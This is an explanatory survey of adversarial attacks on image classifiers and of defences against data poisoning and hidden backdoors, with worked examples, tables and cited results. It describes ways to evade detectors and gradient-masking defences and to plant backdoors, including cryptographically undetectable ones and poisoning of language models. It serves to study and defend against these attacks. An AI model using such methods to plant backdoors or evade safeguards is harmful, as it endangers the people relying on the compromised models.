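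## Can a classifier be trained to resist altered images?

Training can make a classifier much harder to fool, but attackers can still often fool even the best ones. The standard method is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, when attackers can change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 steps out of 255, the best networks now label about 75% of pictures correctly under strong attack, while ordinary networks get almost none right. Many other defences seemed to work until someone broke them with a better attack.

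### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training pictures as they are. Mądry and colleagues looked instead for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each picture an attacker could make:

choose *θ* to minimise the average of [the maximum over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)], with every change in *δ* between −*ε* and +*ε*

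The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. The program alternates between the two. For each batch of pictures, it uses projected gradient descent, the many-step attack, to alter the pictures so that they fool the current network. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, which keep their correct labels. For the next batch, it runs the attack again on the updated network.

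If the loss were low for the worst allowed change to an image, no allowed change could fool the network. But the attack used in training only approximates the worst change, so adversarial training gives good evidence that the network resists altered images, not proof.

The attack used to alter the training images has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the one-step attack with a high limit on the size of the changes, the networks resisted only the narrow range of changes that attack produces and had no resistance to the many-step attack. The network also has to be large, because separating every allowed version of every picture takes a more complicated boundary than separating only the originals. Some small networks trained against the many-step attack gave every picture the same label.

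Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, consider the method impractical for large vision-language models, partly for this reason.

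Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks got 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. The earlier example of ear shape and fur pattern suggests that accuracy falls because adversarial training teaches the network to ignore the fur, which is its best clue in unaltered pictures.

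*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 published models. On ImageNet, models trained to resist attacks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. The true gap may be larger, because the ordinary ImageNet models were trained with their original recipes, and newer recipes produce more accurate models.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

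Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. Most researchers now measure it with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, which the public leaderboard RobustBench also uses to rank models. The table combines the leaderboard's best entries, as Bunzel recorded them in July 2026, with results from separate papers.

| Pictures and budget | Model | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
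| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide ResNet, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer, 2026 | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leaderboard's best | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B, 2026 | 76.3% | 56.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leaderboard's best | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The 2017 model was tested only against a many-step gradient attack, so AutoAttack might have lowered its score further. Some of the failures in the last column would also happen without an attack. The best CIFAR-10 model gets 6.4% of unaltered pictures wrong, and the attack adds another 18.3 percentage points.

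The two results from 2026 come from Huang, Chen and Lin's *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, which shows how much of the progress since 2017 has come from extra data. Robust accuracy was 55.3% for networks trained only on CIFAR-10's real pictures, 63.4% for those that also had a million pictures from an image generator, and 67.3% for those with 20 million, although the networks with more pictures also trained for longer. This supports the theory that resistance to attack requires more examples than ordinary accuracy. Huang and colleagues then trained the classifier's features to resemble those inside the generator, which added between about half a point and two points.

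The leaderboard, whose newest entry dates from 2024, omits at least one stronger model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a giant vision transformer on about a billion pictures from the web, mostly shrunk to 84 pixels across to save computing. It reached 83.9% on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 71.0% under attack, apparently at the usual budget of 4/255. The paper reports an improvement of 11.4 points over the previous record. A robust accuracy figure applies only to the kind of change tested, and the same model scored only 46.7% when the attack's limit applied to the total of all changes instead of to each one, which allows large changes to a few values.

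### A predicted ceiling near 90%

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data could close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data, and fitted formulas to the results. With perfect generated pictures, one of the formulas becomes

loss = *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β* + *E*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but *E* stays the same, which limits robust accuracy to about 90% at 8/255. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The formulas still helped the researchers use computing more efficiently, and their best network set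 a record of 73.7%.

AutoAttack fooled that network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people labelled the altered versions of those pictures and got about 64% right on average, roughly 25 points below their score on the originals. If people would get the other 7,371 right, as the network did, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because the object had become unrecognisable or the picture now seemed to show something else. Small alterations can therefore change what a person sees, at least in pictures 32 pixels across. Excluding the invalid pictures raised the network's score to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, so people still did much better.

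The comparison with people is weak evidence for an exact ceiling, because all three people were members of the research team and the attack had targeted the network rather than them. The close match with the formula could also be partly luck. But the slow progress since then fits the prediction that scale alone would bring small gains. By July 2026, the leaderboard's best score was only 1.6 points above the 2024 record.

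### Defences that hid the gradient

Many defences that did not use adversarial training at first looked much stronger than they were. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained a common reason such defences failed. They examined nine recent defences and found that seven made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

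Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the picture reaches the network. Values of 117, 118 and 119 all become 112. Since a tiny change makes no difference to the output, the gradient is zero, and an attack that follows the gradient does not change the picture. A tester might wrongly conclude that the defence works. Changing 119 to 121 makes the rounded value jump from 112 to 128, so a change of 2 by the attacker becomes a change of 16 in the network's input. The attacker can find the useful changes by calculating the gradient as if the rounding were not there, or by attacking a similar network that has no rounding and relying on the attack to transfer.

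Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing each picture by a random amount. The gradient then differs every time the attacker computes it, so a single gradient is a poor guide. The attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradients over many random draws, much as averaging over simulated views produced the turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle".

Researchers still make this mistake. In 2025, Yagoda and colleagues proposed a classifier that used features from an image generator and relied heavily on randomness. When Huang and colleagues tested it with the averaging method, its robust accuracy fell substantially.

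A fair test therefore has to use an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Several checks can show that a test was too weak. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. An attacker who knows the network's weights should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for testing robustness, looks for a suspicious gap between the two. If the attacker is allowed to make very large changes to the images, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, because every picture could be turned grey. If it doesn't, the attack is failing for some reason other than the network's strength.

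Even a good standard attack can miss weaknesses that another finds. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), four ImageNet models tested at 4/255 scored 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under a 100-step gradient attack.

RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness when labelling a picture, because tests with standard attacks tend to make them look more robust than they are. Its maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks and aim to report the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. Adaptive attacks take a lot of work and must be tailored to each defence, so no single program can replace them.

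### A proof that holds within a radius

Randomised smoothing protects against untested attacks by proving that no attack can succeed if it changes the picture by less than a certain amount. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and uses a classifier to label them all. It then returns the most common label.

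The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. If the classifier gives the top label to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, and *p* is above one half, that label cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

radius = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, gives the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share *p* of the bell curve lies. For *p* = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with *σ* = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

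The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the picture, and altering the picture moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the boundary of the top label's region is flat and perpendicular to the direction of the move. If 90% of the cloud is inside the region, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, and the attacker must move the centre that far to reduce the label's share to one half. Any other shape of boundary would require at least as large a move, so the proof holds for every classifier and every attack, including future ones.

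A radius of 0.64 is small when a change is spread across a whole picture. The proof would cover a change of up to 163 steps out of 255 to a single pixel value. But if an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel picture equally, the proof covers only 0.64 ÷ √150,528 = 0.00165 each, or less than half a step. The change to the panda, one step per value, had a size of about 1.5, well outside the radius.

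More noise does not always help. Doubling *σ* to 1 would double the radius if *p* stayed at 0.9, but the extra noise also makes the picture harder to recognise. If *p* fell to 0.7, the radius would be only 0.52.

The proof also doesn't show that the label is right, since a smoothed classifier can be consistently wrong. It doesn't cover changes that are large in pixel values but leave the object obvious, such as a small rotation, a different camera angle or most visible patches. The value of *p* is also only an estimate. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, a developer can be 95% confident only that *p* is above about 0.88, and the radius shrinks to about 0.6. Labelling so many copies of each picture is slow. Huang and colleagues also note that methods with proofs often resist actual attacks less well than adversarial training does.

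### Spotting altered pictures

A system could detect altered pictures and refuse to answer, rather than try to label them correctly. But the attacker can try to fool the detector as well. In a 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner reported bypassing ten detection methods.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, used models like CLIP to measure how similar each picture is to a fixed set of general phrases. An attack that makes a model mistake a ship for a truck may also disturb the picture's similarity to phrases unrelated to either. The detector checks whether related phrases get similar scores, how far the scores differ from those of clean pictures, and how much they shift after a slight change to the picture. A small network then classifies the picture as clean or attacked.

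The detector separated clean from altered pictures well when it had trained on the same kind of attack, and it kept much of that ability on unfamiliar kinds. In the standard tests, the attacker knew everything about the vision-language model but tried only to change the model's label, not to deceive the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested attackers who took the detector into account, and those results are a better guide to its value for security.

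False alarms can make even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pictures. Among a million pictures, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

A self-driving car needs images of the road even when they may have been altered, so Peng and colleagues combined detection with repair. Their system for driving models covers suspected patches with grey. If changes are spread over the whole picture, it adds corrective text to the model's instructions. Across their tests, the average improvement was 3.83% against patches and only 1.06% against changes to the whole picture.

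### Road signs described in words

Adversarial training usually prepares a network for small changes to every pixel, whereas a road sign is more likely to have a sticker or a shadow on it. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tried to improve resistance to such changes without training on altered images.

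A vision-language model first describes each type of sign, for example as a red sign with a white bar. CLIP's text network turns the descriptions into lists of numbers. During training, one extra loss pulls the sign classifier's features for each picture towards the numbers for the correct sign's description, and another uses the similarity between sign names to show which classes are closely related. After training, the developer removes the language parts, so they don't slow the classifier down. The table shows accuracy on a German collection with 43 types of sign, for two of the four networks tested.

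| Pictures | ResNet-18, before | ResNet-18, after | Swin-T, before | Swin-T, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 96.0% | 99.99% | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| Added light | 75.8% | 79.4% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| Added shadow | 61.4% | 73.9% | 71.1% | 74.4% |
| Printed patches | 50.4% | 54.8% | 66.9% | 69.1% |

The method improved every result in the table without reducing accuracy on clean images, which is unusual for a defence. None of the nine other defences in the comparison helped in every case, though some did better on particular attacks. JPEG compression, for instance, raised ResNet-18's accuracy on patches by 8.7 points but lowered it on shadows by 11.8. The comparison left out adversarial training because every method had to train only on clean images.

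Error rates remained high, with ResNet-18 misreading 45% of the signs with patches and Swin-T misreading 31%. The researchers also made all the altered signs to fool a different, fixed network, so the tests measured resistance to transferred attacks. An attacker who targeted the new classifier directly would probably do better, but the study doesn't show by how much.

### Is a small budget the right target?

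Some evidence suggests that researchers have spent years on the wrong problem by focusing on changes of at most 8 steps per pixel value. An attacker can ignore that limit and use a sticker, a written word or an odd camera angle instead. On CIFAR-10, changes within the limit can even turn one animal into another, so Bartoldson and colleagues want tests that exclude invalid pictures.

Resistance to small changes also doesn't make a network classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two attack-resistant ImageNet models confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four models used to make the pictures matched people's choices only 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures made with it.

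The four models' 50% average agreement with people makes adversarial training look less effective than it is. Whenever two models disagree and a person has to side with one, the other must be wrong, so the average was bound to be 50%. A better measure comes from 17 other resistant models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so adversarial training still leaves a gap.

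The case for keeping small budgets is that they make a precise and easy test. A network that changes its answer because of something nobody can see has learned the wrong boundary between its classes, whether or not a criminal would exploit the error. A system that fails this test is also not secure against someone who can alter a file freely, because that person can make small changes too. RobustBench's maintainers add that the research has had other uses, such as making networks easier to interpret and better at adapting to new tasks.

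Both arguments are sound, because a low score at a small budget is strong evidence of weakness, while a high score is only weak evidence of security. How much either score matters depends on how an attacker can reach the system. For a website that screens uploaded pictures, small changes to a file are a realistic threat, and the best model on the leaderboard still fails on a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures, even though they are tiny. For a car's camera, tests with stickers, shadows and real movement are more informative.

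## Can poisoned data and hidden triggers be found?

Defenders can find many backdoors that use one small, fixed trigger and wrong labels. Newer attacks often evade the methods that catch these, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors provably escape every practical test. Defenders can act on the data before training, on the features a network has learned, or on the finished model. Their chance of success depends largely on whether the attacker controlled only some of the data or the whole training process.

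### Checking files before training

A developer can record where each file came from and check that nobody has changed it since. The hashes that maintainers added to LAION-400M let developers check the pictures for changes. A hash can also show that a downloaded network is the same file its publisher released, but not that the publisher trained it honestly. The record of origin therefore matters too, because a developer who finds ten poisoned pictures from one supplier can use the record to identify which other pictures to suspect.

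Cleaning the training data does not stop an attacker who edits a model's weights afterwards, so Abbasi and colleagues recommend tracing and checking model files as well as data. But checking a downloaded file would not catch other attacks they describe, which plant or activate a backdoor by flipping a single bit of the weights once the model is in use.

### Pictures that stand out from their class

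If poisoned pictures get into the training set, the network's own features may give them away. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, considered an attacker who can corrupt the data, and knows how the developer will train the model, but does not do the training. Training tends to make the network respond strongly to the trigger, and the method looks for that response:

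1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Collect the network's features for every training picture with a given label.
3. Subtract the average of these feature lists from each one.
4. Find the main direction, along which the lists vary most.
5. Score each picture by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the pictures with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned pictures expected.
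7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then train a new network on the remaining pictures.

Suppose 100 pictures are labeled "speed limit", but ten of them are stop signs with a yellow square. The trigger feature is 10 for those ten and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1. Each picture's score is its squared difference from that average, which is 9² = 81 for the poisoned pictures and 1 for the others. The average score, which is the variance in this direction, is 9. If the variance in every other direction is at most 4, this is the main direction, and removing the 15 pictures with the highest scores removes all ten poisoned pictures and five clean ones. But if the trigger feature were only 4 for the poisoned pictures, the variance would be 1.44. The main direction could then be something harmless, such as the brightness of the sky, and the method would remove the wrong pictures.

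Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. In one test they added 500 aeroplanes with a small mark and the label "bird". The trained network labelled 89.8% of marked aeroplanes "bird". The method removed all but seven of the 500, and the retrained network labelled 1.5% of marked aeroplanes "bird", compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the poisoned pictures. With only 250 marked aeroplanes, the method missed 57, but retraining still cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93%.

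The method can fail completely when the poisoned pictures have correct labels and no visible trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on classes of 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and even specified which class to examine. The method flagged 135 pictures per class, but in most tests none of them was poisoned. Choosing 135 at random would have caught about 17. The attack had made the poisoned pictures' features resemble those of ordinary pictures in the class, so the poisoned pictures did not stand out.

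### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A company that buys a model may never see its training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for hidden triggers that needs only the model and some correctly labelled pictures. The test applies whether the attacker trained the model or tampered with it later.

For each label, the program searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to nearly every picture. In a normal model, making every road sign look like a speed limit should take a large pattern. In a backdoored one, a small square may be enough. The program adjusts a pattern and a mask, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel:

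altered pixel = (1 − mask) × original pixel + mask × pattern

It minimises

loss for the chosen label + *λ* × sum of the mask values

where *λ* sets how heavily the search penalises large patterns. The program then looks for a label whose pattern is unusually small. Suppose five labels need patterns of size 90, 100, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 100, and the sizes differ from it by 10, 0, 5, 10 and 80. The median difference is 10, which the program multiplies by 1.4826 to make it comparable with a standard deviation. The last label's score is 80 ÷ 14.8, or 5.4, well above the threshold of 2.

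Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, road signs or faces. All six scored above 3, while clean versions scored below 2. The search also flagged some labels that no backdoor targeted, including 23 in a face-recognition model with 1,283 people.

The researchers used the patterns to repair the models. They added each pattern to some training pictures, kept the correct labels, and briefly trained the model on them. This cut the attack success rate from at least 97% to at most 6.7% in all six models. For the four models with backdoors from poisoned data, extra training on clean pictures alone left the rate above 93%, as the toy model of the yellow square would suggest.

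An attacker can avoid detection by breaking the test's assumptions. On road signs, the test failed when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the picture, because the pattern was no longer unusually small. It also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 labels had their own triggers. If a trigger works only on stop signs, the test may need 1,806 searches, one for each pair of original and target labels, instead of 43.

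A trigger can also be a change to the whole picture, such as a change of artistic style. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, found that searches for a fixed pattern miss triggers of this kind. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that *Neural Cleanse* can get stuck and miss even the patches it was designed to find. The method can also find a pattern that works for a label nobody has attacked, so a successful search does not prove that someone planted a backdoor.

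### Results on newer attacks

Good results on old attacks have made these defences look stronger than they are. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test them, found that most tests used outdated attacks in which the poisoned images have wrong labels, and that tests almost never included an attacker who knew about the defence. Only about a fifth of the papers used the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The selected defences that the review retested did substantially worse on harder images and against stealthier, adaptive attacks.

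*IU* (2026) introduces a backdoor attack and tests it against three common removal methods: further training, further training after deleting little-used parts of the network, and training the network to imitate a cleaned copy. Most attempts lowered the attack success rate by less than 5%, and the detection methods tested also did poorly. These results cover only one attack and come from its designers, so they do not give a general failure rate for the defences.

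Abbasi and colleagues reach a similar view in their 2025 survey. Older tools work well when the attacker reuses one patch on many pictures. They struggle when the trigger differs from picture to picture, when the attacker has edited the weights, or when the developer adapted a network that already contained the backdoor. Defences for classifiers also may not work for detectors, where an attacker may want an object to be missed rather than mislabelled.

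### A guarantee from many votes

Another approach limits the harm poisoned pictures can do without trying to find them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set among many models, which then vote on each new picture. A fixed calculation on each training picture decides which model receives it, so adding or removing one picture, however harmful, affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

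Suppose 1,000 models vote on a road sign, with 600 votes for "stop", 300 for "speed limit" and the rest for other labels. The attacker gains most by moving votes directly from the first label to the second. After 149 changes to the training set, "stop" still wins by 451 to 449. A 150th change could produce a tie, which the system settles by the order of the labels in its list. For any order, the guaranteed number is

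(600 − 300 − 1) ÷ 2, rounded down = 149

The guarantee also means that if the developer's data already contains up to 149 added pictures, training without them would have given the same answer. Altering a picture counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers at most 74 altered pictures.

Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The last column below shows how many changes can be made while at least half of the test pictures are still certain to get a correct label.

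| Training set | Models | Accuracy | Guaranteed changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Even a vote of 50 models is about 25 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network, which gets about 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures right. With 1,000 models, each learns from about 50 pictures and is right only 23% of the time, so a lead like the one in the example would be rare. The guarantees also cover few changes compared with real attacks. The backdoor attack that altered only 25 hard images made 50 changes, because each alteration counts as two. The vote might still resist such an attack, but there is no proof that it would.

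If the attacker can change only labels, dividing the training data among many models reduces accuracy much less, because every model can learn features from all the pictures and needs only its own share of the labels. In this setting, Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 correctly, and for at least half of the test pictures they could tolerate 392 wrong training labels.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool the models without poisoned data. Unlike the guarantee from randomised smoothing, it holds however much a picture is changed, as long as the number of changed training pictures stays within a limit.

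*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each training picture in several models. Better voting methods may not improve it much further. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting among models that learn as efficiently as possible is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so larger guarantees would depend mainly on models that can learn from fewer pictures.

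### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. In the setting they consider, an attacker corrupts part of the training set and a defender searches that set for the corrupted pictures.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". But a collection could also contain many cats in hats because people like to photograph them. Some triggers also exist without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball".

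Detection can still work, but each method depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to break. The spectral signatures method relies on poisoned pictures having unusual features, and *Neural Cleanse* relies on the trigger being small. A record of origin can help because it adds information that is not in the picture, such as who supplied the pictures of cats in hats.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one where each extra training picture containing it changes the model's answers most. They trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 to estimate how each training picture affected each answer. They then removed the group of pictures that most strongly supported one another's labels. For four of their eight attacks, the table shows accuracy on test pictures with the trigger. ISPL, an earlier method,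 looks for training pictures that do not help the model label the others.

| Poisoned pictures | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5%, wrong labels | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 5%, wrong labels | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| 5%, correct labels | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 10%, correct labels, simpler attack | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

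Spectral signatures did badly here against attacks with wrong labels, which they had handled well in the original tests. They did much better against an attack with correct labels. A defence's record against one version of an attack is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against another. The new method was the most consistent, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In one of the eight tests, its assumption failed until the researchers trained the networks on smaller parts of the data. They found the problem by checking which pictures were poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

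### When the attacker trains the model

A dishonest company that trains a model for a customer can hide a backdoor much more thoroughly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about this attacker in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Both results rely on standard assumptions that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems.

An attacker can hide a trigger in any model so that a customer who can only send in inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find it. The method uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. If tiny changes to an input encode a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered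 and original models differ. A customer who can read the weights might still notice the added check.

The other result holds even if the customer has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the correct data but secretly chooses the starting numbers, which are supposed to be random. No efficient test can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, networks with a single hidden layer and models built on random features. The proof does not cover the deep networks that recognise images today, but it rules out an efficient test that works for every kind of model.

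A customer could ask the company to prove that it ran the agreed training program, and could either supply the random numbers for training or verify how the company chose them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes much more computing than the training itself. These proofs are also more suitable for a customer who only rents computers than for one who relies on the company to design the training.

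A backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker can only poison data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model can learn that rule in training, a defender can learn it through the same training, with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. In tests on four language models, the attacker's training and the defender's both reached about 85% to 94% accuracy on a simple secret rule, but did no better than guessing on a much more complicated one.

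Kaneko's proof doesn't cover attacks that compute training pictures to suit the trigger, as many clean-label attacks do. It also addresses working out the attacker's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs representative examples of inputs with and without the trigger, and may get them only by testing the model for weaknesses or investigating a past attack.
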